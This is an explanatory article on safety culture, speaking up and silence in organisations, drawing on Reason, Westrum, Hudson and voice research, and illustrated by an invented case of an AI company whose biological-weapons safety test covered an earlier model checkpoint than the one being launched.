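# Organisational culture and the raising of safety concerns in AI companies

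## What do information culture, safety culture and concern-raising mean?

Information culture is an organisation's habitual way of handling information, above all unwelcome information. Safety culture is the shared values and practices that determine how much weight safety gets in an organisation's work. Concern-raising means telling someone with the power to act that something may be unsafe, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. Researchers developed these ideas mainly in nuclear power, aviation and medicine, where the people closest to a hazard often know about it long before anyone else does. A similar gap in knowledge exists at companies that build advanced AI systems.

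In an invented case, an engineer is going through the test records two weeks before the launch of a new AI model. One record shows that the model passed a safety test of whether it would give useful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. But the version label in the log belongs to a copy saved three weeks earlier, before the last round of training, and the company is about to release the later copy. Rerunning the test would take about a week. Nobody has lied, and the later copy might well pass too, but only the engineer knows that it hasn't been tested.

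Her employer is a frontier AI company, one that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do. Such a company usually publishes a safety framework, which sets rules for testing its models and for the safeguards that severe risks require. Typically, the company lists dangerous abilities, sets the level at which each would become a severe risk, and promises to test for that level and have protections ready if a model reaches it. The framework depends on test results that describe the model people will actually use. But training produces a series of saved copies, which can differ in what they can and will do. Outsiders mostly see the finished product and a summary the company wrote, not the logs, the earlier copies, the dropped tests or the odd behaviour that staff ran into during internal use. Outside testers with access to the model can sometimes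 find what staff missed, but a published score looks the same whichever copy produced it, so staff may be the only people who know about a mistake like this one.

### The six stages of a warning

For the engineer's discovery to do any good, it has to get through six stages:

1. Someone notices the problem. She reads the label and sees what it implies.
2. She speaks, to a colleague or to her manager.
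3. Others pass it on, without losing or softening the point.
4. A decision-maker weighs it against the launch date and everything else.
5. Someone does something, such as rerunning the test or delaying the launch.
6. Someone tells her the outcome.

Noticing a problem and speaking up depend mainly on the speaker, and every step from passing the concern on to reporting back depends on the listeners. This division is a bit rough. The speaker can notice a problem only if she has access to the logs, and whether she speaks up depends partly on how she expects people to react. A clear warning with the log attached is also easier to pass on and harder to dismiss.

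Telling an engineer what came of her concern affects whether people raise the next one. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, the psychologist James Reason (1997) put lack of trust and fear of reprisals at the top of his list of reasons people don't file safety reports, but he also included the extra work and the suspicion that management will do nothing. An engineer who hears nothing back has some grounds for that suspicion, even if the company reran the test without telling her.

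Small losses at each stage add up quickly. In a hypothetical case where each of the first five stages works 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of warnings lead to action (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In practice, the stages are probably not independent, because failures at different stages can share a cause, which is what people usually mean by culture. Where engineers are afraid to speak, for example, middle managers are probably afraid to pass concerns on too.

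### Organisational culture

Reason adopted a definition of organisational culture in which shared values (what is important) and shared beliefs (how things work) interact with an organisation's structures and controls to produce norms, "the way we do things around here". At the engineer's company, one such norm might be that nobody reopens a test once the model has passed, even though no rule forbids it.

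Social scientists disagree about whether a culture is something an organisation *is* (the values and beliefs of everyone in it) or something it *has* (practices and controls that managers can alter). Reason (1997) favoured the second view, arguing that changing adults' values is close to impossible while changing their practices is merely hard. Reason (1998), in *Achieving a safe culture*, accepted both views and added that new ways of acting can lead to new ways of thinking. Managers at the AI company can therefore require a matching version label on any test result before it reaches the launch meeting, even though they cannot order anyone to care about the labels.

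Understanding a company's culture takes more than reading its values page. The psychologist Edgar Schein advised looking for places where practice differs from stated values, and then asking what drives the practice. nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture* passes this advice on to people in the nuclear industry. If a company promises to test its final models but its staff routinely test whichever copy is to hand, the routine is better evidence of the culture than the promise.

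A strong culture can also be unsafe. Reason's example is the Royal Navy between the 1860s and the 1880s, when captains won promotion by keeping their ships shiny. Everyone involved was diligent and agreed on what good work looked like, but crews took the armoured watertight doors off their hinges and polished them until they were no longer watertight.

### Safety culture and the flow of information

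The term "safety culture" came into use through the inquiries into the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in a report on the accident that year but left its meaning open. The group later defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that make safety an overriding priority, so that safety issues receive "the attention warranted by their significance". Managers are responsible for providing a framework of policy, resources and clear responsibilities, and staff for responding with a questioning attitude, since people can follow good procedures mechanically and still miss the danger. The group expected everyone in the industry to reply that they already did all this, so it added a long list of questions that organisations could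 use to examine themselves.

The 1986 report relied on what Soviet experts told the IAEA group, and it emphasised violations by the plant's operators. By the time the group returned to the accident in 1992, it had learned of a flaw that the Soviet side had not mentioned, discovered in 1983 at another plant, Ignalina in Lithuania. Under some conditions, inserting the control rods to shut the reactor down could at first increase its power. The chief design engineer told the other plants with this type of reactor about the flaw and said that design changes would follow. He made none, and the plants did not adopt the precautions he recommended. Many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur, but almost exactly those conditions occurred on the night of the accident. The group judged that inserting the rods was probably a decisive contributing factor.

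In this case, someone noticed the danger, someone spoke up and others passed the warning on. The warning failed when people assessed it, and according to the IAEA group, the matter was then apparently forgotten. The group concluded that safety culture had been deficient throughout the Soviet design, operating and regulatory organisations, as well as at the plant. Even so, people have continued to blame the control room staff. Reason's 1998 account still begins the night's events with an operator error that cut the reactor's power, although the group had reported six years earlier that there was probably no such error.

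Chernobyl also illustrates information flow, which is how reliably knowledge gets from the people who have it to the people who need it, in time and in a form they can use. The operators had to keep a minimum margin of control-rod capacity in the core. The equipment that calculated the margin stood about 50 metres from the control console and took 10 to 15 minutes to work through its measurements. The IAEA group thought the operator probably did not know the figure during the critical part of the test. Even a prompt figure might not have alarmed the operators, because they believed that the limit was there to help them balance power across the core and did not realise that falling below it made the reactor more dangerous.

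A large number of reports does not guarantee that information flows well. Flight Safety Australia's *Making excellence possible* cites the psychologist Patrick Hudson's observation that the 100 staff on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig were handing in 110 safety cards a day shortly before the blowout that killed 11 workers. The article also relays the International Civil Aviation Organization's list of symptoms of poor safety culture, which begins with fewer hazard reports than expected. A manager can therefore take little reassurance from the number of reports, whether high or low. The article includes a more useful definition from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who describes a safety culture as one that "allows the boss to hear bad news".

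Information culture is, roughly, the way an organisation's culture shapes what its staff believe is safe to share. *The case for change* (Cahill, Cullen and Gaynor, 2022), a study of aviation workers, notes this influence. It cites the sociologist Ron Westrum's division of organisations into pathological ones, which hide information, bureaucratic ones, which restrain it, and generative ones, which value it.

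### Reason's five components

Reason thought the IAEA's definition described an ideal but not how to reach it. He instead split safety culture into parts that managers could build, each depending on another. His goal was an *informed culture*, in which the people who run a system have current knowledge of the human, technical, organisational and environmental factors that determine its safety. For most purposes he equated this with a safety culture. Workers hold much of that knowledge, so an informed culture needs a *reporting culture*, in which people are prepared to report their own errors and near misses. They will do so only if they trust the organisation to handle blame fairly. That requires a *just culture*, in which the organisation leaves honest errors unpunished but still disciplines reckless conduct. In his foreword to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide from the Global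 Aviation Information Network, Reason called this "the all-important early step".

The other two components concern what happens once the information has arrived. In a *flexible culture*, when events move fast, control passes from the normal hierarchy to whoever on the spot knows most, and returns afterwards. In a *learning culture*, people are able to draw the right conclusions from the information and willing to make large changes. At the AI company, flexibility would mean that the testing specialists, not the most senior person in the room, judge whether the old result still holds. Learning would mean rerunning the test and also asking how the wrong copy got into it. NASA's *SMA Program Profile* (2014) adapts the list by replacing "informed" with "engaged", meaning how far employees take part in the other four.

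Reason argues that culture matters in hazardous industries because it is the one influence that reaches every layer of defence, including engineers, alarms and inspectors. Each layer has gaps, and a disaster happens only when the gaps line up, which rarely happens by chance. Culture can open gaps in all the layers at once and, worse, leave them open. Any complex system will have weaknesses that nobody has spotted, so Reason judges a culture by what people do about the weaknesses they know of.

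Reason's statistical support is weaker. In 1995 the risk of being in a fatal accident varied by a factor of 42 between the world's airlines, though they flew similar aircraft with crews trained to similar standards. He attributed most of the gap to safety culture. He may be right, but the comparison includes no measure of any airline's culture, and he granted that national and company resources also play a part.

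### Psychological safety, voice and silence

Whether an engineer raises a concern at all depends a good deal on her immediate team. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) defines team psychological safety as a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk-taking, meaning that members are confident the others will not embarrass, reject or punish someone for speaking up. Edmondson distinguished this from permissiveness and constant good cheer. She also distinguished it from cohesion, because members of a close-knit group can be the least willing to disagree with one another.

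She had seen the contrast in an earlier study of drug errors in hospitals. A nurse in one team said that mistakes were serious because the drugs were toxic, "so you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager". A nurse in another team at the same hospital said, "You get put on trial!" Both had the same employer and presumably much the same official policy. This is why psychological safety and safety culture need separate names. The engineer's own team may welcome her warning, but it still has to reach people outside the team who have never met her.

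Researchers call speaking up at work *voice*. *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2014) describes voice as informal and discretionary. An employee chooses to bring an idea, a concern or news of a problem to someone higher up who could act on it, hoping to improve things. *Silence* means knowingly withholding such input. For example, an employee who sees a problem in a test log and decides it is someone else's business is silent, but a colleague who never opened the log is uninformed rather than silent. A manager who asks for objections in a meeting and hears none cannot tell whether people are withholding concerns or have none.

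### Four ways of raising the matter

Morrison (2022), in a follow-up also called *Employee Voice and Silence*, does not count talk that stays among peers or whistleblowing to outsiders as voice. Concern-raising is a broader term, and the engineer's discovery could take any of four forms.

It would most likely begin as an ordinary concern. She tells the head of testing that the label looks wrong, he checks, and they book a rerun. Most concerns in a healthy organisation presumably end at about this stage, and nobody thinks of raising them as brave.

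Suppose instead that he agrees about the label but argues that the last round of training was minor and the old result still holds. She thinks it might not. This is a professional disagreement between two competent people who have the same facts. Neither is hiding anything, and she could be wrong. They need someone with the authority and knowledge to decide, and preferably a written record of both views. Treating him as a wrongdoer would be unfair, and treating her as a troublemaker would teach the rest of the team to keep such doubts to themselves.

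A formal report goes to a compliance office, a hotline or a board member through a channel set up for the purpose. She might make one if the launch papers now state that the company tested the final model and her manager has told her to drop the subject. The report creates a record and gives a named person the job of answering it. Making it already counts as whistleblowing, which means reporting wrongdoing or danger through a formal internal channel, to an authority or to the public.

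External whistleblowing takes the same concern, that a label in a log does not match the model about to launch, outside the company to a regulator, a legislator or a journalist. The employee loses most of her control over what happens next, and she may have to disclose confidential material to make her case. Retaliation is punishment for raising a concern, such as dismissal, demotion or loss of pay, and it can follow any of the four steps, including a private conversation with the head of testing. People do not always take these steps in order. An employee who has seen a colleague's internal report go unanswered may go straight to a regulator, and one who trusts her manager may never need the hotline.

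## How does Westrum sort organisations by the way they handle information?

How far the engineer's warning gets depends heavily on what people at her company usually do with unwelcome news. Ron Westrum sorts organisations into three types by what information serves in them. It serves personal power in pathological organisations, departmental rules and turf in bureaucratic ones, and the mission in generative ones. According to Patrick Hudson (2014) in *The Human Factor*, Westrum first presented the types at a World Bank workshop in 1988. Westrum published a full account, aimed at hospitals, in 2004.

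Westrum defines culture as an organisation's pattern of response to the problems and opportunities it meets. He compares it to an individual's personality, and thinks it also shows in small things as well as large ones. He cites the political scientist Robert Putnam, who rated Italy's new regional governments on 12 measures of performance. The regions that passed their budgets on time also tended to provide day-care centres and answer their letters. Westrum proposes that the way an organisation handles information similarly reveals its culture, so managers who hide a small piece of bad news will probably hide a large one.

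### From leaders' preoccupations to information flow

Westrum proposes that leaders shape how an organisation handles information. They show what they care about through symbolic acts and through the people they promote, fund and punish. Most staff learn to read these signals and focus on whatever brings rewards. Leaders sideline those who don't. In time the workforce treats information much as its leaders do. Westrum calls this a hypothesis, but one based on a good deal of observation.

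Where leaders care most about their own power, people hoard information or use it against rivals. In 2003 the chief actuary of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, produced budget estimates that the administration disliked. His boss told him to keep quiet about them or lose his job.

Where leaders care about rules and turf, information travels through the standard channels, which may be too slow for a crisis or may not exist. On 11 September 2001, the New York police knew that the north tower of the World Trade Center was about to collapse but failed to tell the firefighters inside. Westrum (2016), in *Getting information flow*, a talk to a Canadian transport safety conference, describes a similar but slower failure. In 1992, American helicopters and fighter jets had a near miss over Iraq. The problem came up one night in a bar shared by the US Army and Air Force,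 but nobody reported it because it wasn't clear whose job that was. Two years later, American jets shot down two Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people.

Where leaders care about the mission, people ask who needs the information now and get it to them by any route that works, across departmental lines if necessary. Westrum's ideal example is the rescue of the Apollo 13 crew after an explosion in space.

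The table below follows the one in DORA's *Generative organizational culture*, a guide from Google Cloud's research programme on software teams.

| | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | Power | Rules | Performance |
| Cooperation | Low | Modest | High |
| People who bring bad news | Managers punish them | Managers neglect them | Managers train them |
| Responsibility | People shirk it | People define it narrowly | People share the risks |
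| Links between departments | Managers discourage them | Managers tolerate them | Managers encourage them |
| Failure | Leads to scapegoating | Leads to justice | Leads to inquiry |
| New ideas | Managers crush them | They cause problems | People put them into practice |

In Westrum's original wording, which Geraghty keeps in *Westrum’s Organisational Cultural Typologies*, pathological organisations "shoot" the messenger. Training messengers means making it clear that managers want bad news so that they can improve things. "Justice" in the bureaucratic column presumably means finding out who broke which rule and applying the right penalty. This is narrower than Reason's just culture, which also aims to keep people reporting.

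### Alignment, awareness and empowerment

Westrum thinks culture has such wide effects because it changes three things about the people inside it. *Alignment* is whether they identify with the mission, their department, or a boss and his clique. *Awareness* is how much they know about the wider situation. *Empowerment* is how free they feel to think, speak and act beyond their own job. The engineer needs all three to raise her concern. She has to care more about the model's safety than about her team's record of hitting dates, know that the launch decision relies on this test, and believe that speaking up is her business.

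A lack of awareness can cause damage even when nobody is hiding anything. Technicians building the Hubble Space Telescope improvised a change to a measuring rod without clearing it with the engineers, not knowing it would leave the telescope unable to produce a clear image. Westrum puts the cost of the repair at about $3 billion.

A lack of empowerment affects what people think as well as what they say, because there is little point in thinking hard about a problem one can't do anything about. Some radiologists noticed early on that certain injured children had probably suffered violence at home. Westrum argues that they often did little with this knowledge because they had little influence outside the hospital.

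Occasionally someone who isn't empowered to speak up has the courage to do it anyway. Colonel Jack Broughton commanded a squadron of American F-106 fighters whose ejection seat had killed 13 pilots. He refused to fly the planes unless a three-star general took personal responsibility for the next death, and the general gave in. The seat was fixed, but an air force that depends on colonels risking their careers to raise safety problems will presumably miss most of them.

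Good information flow has three familiar marks: the information meets a need, arrives in time and is in a usable form. Westrum adds a fourth, which is that its "bill of lading" is intact. A bill of lading is the document that travels with a ship's cargo and records what the cargo is and where it came from. For information, it would be a record of what a claim covers and where it came from. DORA omits this fourth mark, which is the one missing in the engineer's case. The test result reached the right people on time and in a readable form, but the fact that it described a different copy of the model was lost on the way.

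### Six responses to a sign of trouble

Westrum sorts what people in charge do about an anomaly, meaning any sign that something may be wrong, into six responses:

- **Suppression:** they punish or silence whoever raised the problem.
- **Encapsulation:** they isolate the messenger or the facts, so that the message goes no further.
- **Public relations:** they acknowledge the problem but present it so that it looks minor.
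- **Local fix:** they repair the case in front of them and don't look for others.
- **Global fix:** they repair the problem wherever it exists.
- **Inquiry:** they look for the causes underneath it.

He associates suppression with pathological organisations, and global fixes and inquiry with generative ones. Bureaucracies prefer the rest.

Westrum's example of encapsulation comes from aviation. After an ATR-42 airliner crashed in Italy, investigators worded their report carefully to avoid blaming anyone. He says they were under heavy pressure from the French aviation industry. The crash led to no worldwide alert about an instability that could make a wing dip suddenly. In October 1994 an ATR-72, a larger aircraft from the same manufacturer, ran into the same problem and crashed at Roselawn, Indiana. By contrast, when the crew of the American destroyer USS Benfold found a dangerous fuel leak,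 they suggested fixing the fault on every ship in the squadron, though some of the other captains thought this unnecessary.

A local fix doesn't always reflect a narrow attitude. Edmondson found that hospital staff worked around problems the rest of the hospital never heard about, because the channels for reporting them were missing, invisible or too slow.

### The wrong test record at three companies

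Suppose the engineer works at a pathological company. Her head of testing has promised the chief executive a launch date, so he tells her to drop the matter and moves her to another project. Or a rival manager hears about the label and keeps quiet until the launch meeting, where raising it will most embarrass the head of testing. The decision-makers then get the information, but late and from someone who wants to win an argument. Her colleagues see what happened and become less likely to report the next odd label.

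At a bureaucratic company nobody threatens her. The launch rule requires a passed test on file, and there is one. The training team is responsible for the saved copies and the testing team for the scores, but nobody is responsible for checking that they match. Her query has to wait for a meeting that takes place after the launch. Someone may describe the tested copy in the launch summary as "a recent version", which is a public relations response. Or someone may correct the label on this one record, which makes the record accurate but leaves the model untested.

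At a generative company, the head of testing forwards the log to the launch meeting that afternoon, with the version number attached. While the test runs again, a colleague checks whether other tests used the wrong copy too, and someone else works out how the mistake happened. The company might still launch on time, because the people at the meeting could decide, knowing all the facts, that the last round of training was too minor to matter, and they could be wrong. A generative culture makes decision-makers more likely to know about the problem, but it doesn't guarantee that they judge it well.

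### A biopsy audit and a blood supply

Westrum's main example contrasts a small American hospital with Canada's blood authorities. In 1999 a urologist at Sturdy Memorial Hospital in Attleboro, Massachusetts, found that a patient with prostate cancer had previously had a negative biopsy. After a second such case, the hospital audited 279 prostate biopsies from two years and found that its pathologists had misread 20 of them, about 7%. It then announced that outside consultants would check some 6,000 more. Managers reported the errors to the state authorities, kept staff informed and wrote 88,000 letters to patients.

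In the early 1980s, people in Canada began to suspect that HIV and hepatitis were contaminating the national blood supply. Westrum relies on the later Krever public inquiry, which described muted doubts, silenced critics, a slow response and a misled public. While epidemiologists were discussing the danger, haemophiliacs were being told that their blood products were safe. The authorities kept distributing potentially contaminated supplies after safer, heat-treated ones became available. They had also had a full year to study what went wrong in the United States. Westrum counts more than 1,000 deaths from transfusions and many HIV infections among haemophiliacs.

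The contrast between the two cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because a single hospital with a box of old tissue samples had an easier problem than a national system facing a new disease, and could simply pay for a solution. The report that openness did Sturdy no measurable financial harm comes from the hospital itself. The Canadian case also doesn't fit neatly into its category. Westrum classes the response as bureaucratic, a mixture of encapsulation, public relations and local fixes, but muzzling critics sounds a lot like suppression, which he treats as a mark of a pathological organisation.

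### Hudson's ladder

Hudson extended the three types to five and arranged them as a ladder, which he presented at a workshop in Tokyo in 1992. The descriptions below draw on the UK Flight Safety Committee (UKFSC) and on *Moving up the Culture Ladder*, a teaching video by the CAUL OER Collective.

1. **Pathological:** people care less about safety than about not getting caught.
2. **Reactive:** managers take safety seriously, but act only after an accident.
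3. **Calculative:** the organisation has safety systems and collects plenty of data, but people apply the procedures mechanically. This is roughly Westrum's bureaucratic type.
4. **Proactive:** managers and staff come to believe that safety is worthwhile, and workers take more of the initiative.
5. **Generative:** safe working is part of everything people do.

The extra levels are useful because Westrum's scheme has no separate place for a reactive company, which isn't suppressing anything and may follow few rules. A reactive AI company would start checking version labels after an untested model had caused harm. A calculative one would already have a "version checked" box on its launch form, but someone would tick it without opening the log.

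Hudson compares the ladder to a game of snakes and ladders, as Safe Work Australia reports, because organisations can slide down as well as climb. In Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* (2017), he describes how success can cause a slide. Managers see accident figures improve, decide that they have solved the problem and cut back their efforts, which returns the organisation to the reactive rung. A run of launches without incident could have the same effect on an AI company.

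The oil industry turned the ladder into a practical tool. Hudson recalls that after a workshop in the Netherlands in 2000, companies including Shell, Exxon, BP and Chevron agreed to pay for a study of the ladder. Shell's "Hearts and Minds" programme used brochures for small groups of workers, who spent one to three hours identifying how their own practice differed from the next rung and deciding how to close the gap.

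But Hudson's ladder differs slightly from Westrum's typology, because it describes how seriously people take safety rather than how they handle information. Westrum grants that good information flow helps an organisation reach whatever goals it has, and that safety may not be the most important of them. An AI company could therefore be generative about shipping products. Its staff would quickly report anything that threatened the launch date and cooperate well to remove it, perhaps even if it was a safety test.

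### Does the type explain anything?

Explaining failures with Westrum's scheme risks being circular. An investigator finds that warnings were not acted on before a disaster, calls the organisation pathological for that reason, and then blames its pathological culture for the failure to act, so the label adds nothing to the facts that suggested it. Westrum himself asks what assurance there is that the scheme does more than relabel events people already understand, and he concedes that systematic tests are rare. Most of his own examples are open to the same objection, since he chose them knowing how they had turned out.

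Researchers can avoid this problem by classifying an organisation before the outcome is known, using different evidence. As Putnam's letters suggest, a researcher could record what managers did with 50 minor items of bad news, assign the organisation a type, and wait to see how the same managers handled a serious one. If the type failed to predict the response, that would count against the theory. Researchers would need to test many organisations, though, because Westrum claims only a statistical relationship and allows that some organisations do well for other reasons, such as a brilliant algorithm or a charismatic leader.

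Surveys also provide evidence of culture without inferring it from an accident. DORA asks team members to rate six statements from 1 to 7, for example that colleagues actively seek information, and averages the answers. But the average can hide the punishment of messengers, which matters most here. A team that scored 7 on five statements and 1 on the statement that messengers go unpunished would average 6, which looks excellent. DORA averages the answers because it considers them reflections of one underlying trait, and if so, such teams should be uncommon. Hudson and Hudson (2021), in *Safety Culture Stories*, are more sceptical of surveys in general. They call the usual approach ad hoc and self-fulfilling, and want researchers to look at what an organisation does as well as what it says.

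### Mixed organisations and the bureaucratic default

Most organisations have more than one culture. Westrum applies his types to units as well as to whole organisations, and he worries about what happens when a unit differs from the organisation around it. He studied China Lake, an inventive US naval laboratory that was highly generative and drew hostility from elsewhere in the Navy. Pathological units can last for years if they bring in grants, publish a lot or have the right political connections. He says many hospitals have elite units that are notorious for getting away with anything. An AI company's most successful research team might be protected in the same way.

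This matters for the engineer because her warning has to pass from one unit to another. *Revisiting the issue of power in safety research* uses the term "boundary processes" for meetings between groups that differ in expertise, language and ways of seeing a problem. If her team is generative and the launch committee is bureaucratic, a single label for the company would hide where the warning is likely to stall. Cultures also change at different speeds. A new captain transformed the USS Benfold within months, while the regional cultures Putnam described had lasted for centuries.

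Westrum regards the bureaucratic type as a kind of default, like the middle of a bell curve, and suspects that leaders matter most at the two extremes. He thinks bureaucracy is often a compromise between competing interests. That is plausible, but it means his claim that leaders' preoccupations shape everything below them applies least well to what is probably the most common type.

An organisation can have many rules without being bureaucratic in Westrum's sense. IT Revolution's *Westrum's Organizational Model in Technology Organizations* (2021), an extract from a book on software teams, points out that rules can make treatment fair and preserve what an organisation has learned. A rule requiring matching version labels, for example, would help the engineer a great deal. Rules become a problem when following them matters more than their purpose. The extract also describes first-hand experience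 of generative teams in the US government and clearly pathological start-ups.

### What talk of culture can hide

Several social scientists object to the focus on culture. The safety researcher Stian Antonsen (2009) argues that safety research rarely examines power, and so gives an unrealistically harmonious picture of life in organisations. In *Taming Prometheus*, the sociologist Silbey (2009) argues that treating culture as both the cause of disasters and the cure obscures the conflicting interests inside organisations, and tends to direct attention to the attitudes of the workers with the least authority. She wants researchers to ask whether competing interests and rival centres of power can make technology safer.

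Dekker and Nyce (2013), in *There is safety in power, or power in safety*, direct part of this criticism at culture ladders and cite Westrum as an example. Ranking organisations against an ideal pressures managers to look better by whatever means, and gives consultants a reason to keep telling clients they still have a long way to go. Dekker and Nyce also doubt that encouraging people to speak up changes much by itself. A hospital can train junior surgeons to question their seniors, but the juniors still need letters of recommendation from those seniors.

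Some of this criticism doesn't apply to Westrum, because his pathological type largely describes what powerful people do with information, and he traces culture to leaders rather than to the attitudes of junior staff. The criticism of his generative type is harder to answer. He argues that hierarchy recedes and information flows once everyone shares the mission. But the engineer and her head of testing could both sincerely want to make AI safe and still disagree about whether a week's delay would help. He still writes her performance review, and his own bonus may depend on the launch.

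Westrum says that his scheme captures only part of organisational culture, isn't a direct measure of safety culture, and doesn't cover matters such as training and structure. Structure includes who can overrule whom, so a company could score well on every row of his table and still let the person who wants to launch overrule the engineer who objects.

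## Why do people who see a safety problem keep quiet?

The engineer who finds the wrong version label might never mention it. Research on silence at work points to two main reasons. One is fear of harm to herself, such as a bad review or a reputation for being difficult. The other is futility, the belief that speaking up won't change anything. Her manager hears nothing in either case, so he can't tell which reason applies, but the two need different remedies. A promise not to punish the engineer gives her no reason to think anyone will rerun the test. And a manager's record of acting on warnings will do little to reassure her if the people who gave them ended up on worse projects.

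### The reasons people give

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees who were also part-time MBA students. Thirty-four (85%) remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with someone above them. Most people who have worked for a few years could probably think of one, so the more worrying finding is that only about half felt generally comfortable raising problems with their managers.

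They most often avoided discussing the competence of a colleague or boss (37.5%), followed by problems with how the organisation worked (35%). The engineer's discovery involves both, because testing the wrong copy is a fault in the process and reflects badly on the head of testing.

Most people gave more than one reason for keeping quiet, so the shares below overlap.

| What the employee feared or believed | Share of the 40 |
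|---|---|
| She would get a name as a troublemaker, complainer or tattletale | 30% |
| She would damage a working relationship | 27.5% |
| Speaking up would make no difference | 25% |
| She would lose her job or a promotion | 22.5% |
| She would upset someone or get them into trouble | 20% |

Formal punishment ranks only fourth. People worried more about their standing with colleagues. Milliken and colleagues speculate that this is because once someone is known as a troublemaker, her co-workers trust her less, leave her out of discussions and stop cooperating, until she can no longer do her job well. But one interviewee expressed a similar worry when she asked, "will I become an outcast in the family?" At the AI company, the engineer relies on the training team to send her saved copies promptly. If they start answering her messages last, her tests will run late and her reviews will suffer,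 even though nobody has done anything a manager could call retaliation.

People may also keep quiet out of concern for others, rather than out of fear or a belief that speaking up is futile. An engineer may like the head of testing and not want him to look bad two weeks before a launch.

The sample was small and fairly young, and about a third of the interviewees gave their inexperience or low rank as a reason for keeping quiet. Senior staff might speak up more readily, or they might have more to lose by doing so.

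### Bad news and unspoken rules

People dislike passing on bad news even when nobody is likely to punish them for it. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the MUM effect in 1970, as in keeping mum. According to Milliken and colleagues, hierarchy seems to make it stronger, and several studies found that subordinates play down bad news to their superiors. Ambitious employees and those who distrust their boss may do this most, though the evidence is inconsistent. Often people soften the message rather than withhold it. For example, an engineer who knows that the final model is untested might tell the head of testing that there is a small labelling issue to tidy up after the launch. The head of testing would then have no reason to suspect that the model is untested.

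Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied the unspoken rules behind this kind of caution. An implicit voice theory is a belief about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate that people take for granted. In the first of four studies, interviews at a large corporation suggested that such beliefs made people reluctant to offer even suggestions meant to help the company. The second used surveys to see whether the beliefs were common more widely. *Implicit voice theories* (2012), a blogger's notes on the paper, lists five of them. In the engineer's case they would run roughly like this:

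- The head of testing identifies with the testing process, so he will take criticism of it personally.
- She shouldn't say anything until she has solid data or a solution.
- She mustn't go over his head.
- She mustn't embarrass him in front of others.
- People who raise problems damage their careers.

According to the same notes, the five beliefs added significantly to the explanation of why people stay silent.

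People who follow such rules may not feel afraid. Detert and Edmondson, quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, write that speaking up can seem risky "because it seems wrong or out of place". A team may therefore truthfully answer no when its manager asks whether anyone is afraid to speak.

Employees also learn these rules from what happens to their colleagues. One of Milliken and colleagues' interviewees had seen "people's throats torn out for raising concerns", and another knew only what the boss had told someone else who complained. A new head of testing could therefore take over a team that already keeps quiet about problems, without having discouraged anyone from speaking up.

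The rule about solid data is especially unhelpful to the engineer. She already doubts her evidence, since she may have misread the log, or the training team may have run the right test and filed it somewhere else. She also can't show that the final model is unsafe without rerunning the test. But she has good reason to think that nobody has tested the final model, and if her manager wants to hear about such concerns, he has to treat that as enough to start a conversation.

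### When silence looks like agreement

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when people privately share a doubt but each takes the others' silence as a sign that they don't. Suppose five people at a launch meeting have all wondered whether the safety test covered the final model. Each sees that the other four seem calm and concludes that somebody must have checked. The silence also makes each of them less sure of the doubt, because they assume a real problem would have bothered someone more senior.

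To leaders, an open secret looks similar to a concern that each employee thinks is theirs alone, but employees who keep an open secret know that others share their concern. Of the 34 people in Milliken and colleagues' study who had kept quiet about something, 26 said that their colleagues knew about the issue and also felt uncomfortable raising it. In *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken imagine a chief executive who has no clothes on, and whose staff whisper about it behind closed doors. When an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 with a public warning about AI, a colleague wrote in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying", according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026).

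If the people at the launch meeting each think they are alone in their doubts, a manager can help a lot by asking each of them separately and then reading out the answers. If the problem is an open secret, the manager might learn something from this, but the staff would not. They need a reason to believe that the manager will act, or won't punish whoever speaks first. Open secrets are also easier to document than pluralistic ignorance, because people who each believe they are alone don't discuss their doubts in group chats that could leak.

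### Voice and silence have different causes

An employee who speaks up often can still be withholding a serious concern. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) combined the results of earlier studies to test whether people who speak up more also hold back less. An engineer either raises a particular concern or stays silent about it. Over six months, though, she might report ten broken tools and scheduling problems and keep quiet about the one thing that threatens the launch.

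Psych Safety's *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, a detailed summary of the paper, reports a correlation of −0.15 between voice and silence, where −1 would make them perfect opposites and 0 would make them unrelated. The analysis covered 162 papers, with more than 50,000 respondents for voice and about 12,500 for silence. Knowing how often someone speaks up therefore gives a manager almost no idea of how much that person is holding back.

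Sherf and colleagues then compared two possible causes. The first is *perceived impact*, the belief that speaking up can change something, which is the opposite of futility. The second is *psychological safety*, which is roughly the absence of fear.

| Share of the predicted variation in | Perceived impact | Psychological safety |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | 67% | 28% |
| Silence | 11% | 85% |

These figures compare the two causes with each other. They don't measure how well the causes predict behaviour overall, so even the cause with the 85% share might predict little of it.

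Sherf and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing two systems of motivation, one for pursuing rewards and one for avoiding threats. People speak up to achieve something, so whether they do depends most on whether they think they can achieve it. Feeling threatened matters most to whether they withhold concerns, because they do that to protect themselves.

A second study followed employees for six months and found the same pattern. Voice and silence in one month did not predict perceived impact or psychological safety later, which makes it less likely that speaking up or staying silent shapes those perceptions rather than the other way round. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to a psychologically safer team, so something else, such as a good manager, could still explain part of the result. *When is silence golden?*, a meta-analysis, found a similar split, with psychological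 safety explaining much of the predictable variation in silence and factors such as autonomy explaining much of the predictable variation in voice.

In its summary of the paper, Research Square suggests that managers try to convince people that speaking up has an effect by asking for ideas and explaining what happened to each one, including why they dropped any. To reduce fear, managers should watch how they and others react, protect people from a backlash, and offer several ways to raise concerns, such as private meetings, anonymous surveys and meetings with the boss's boss.

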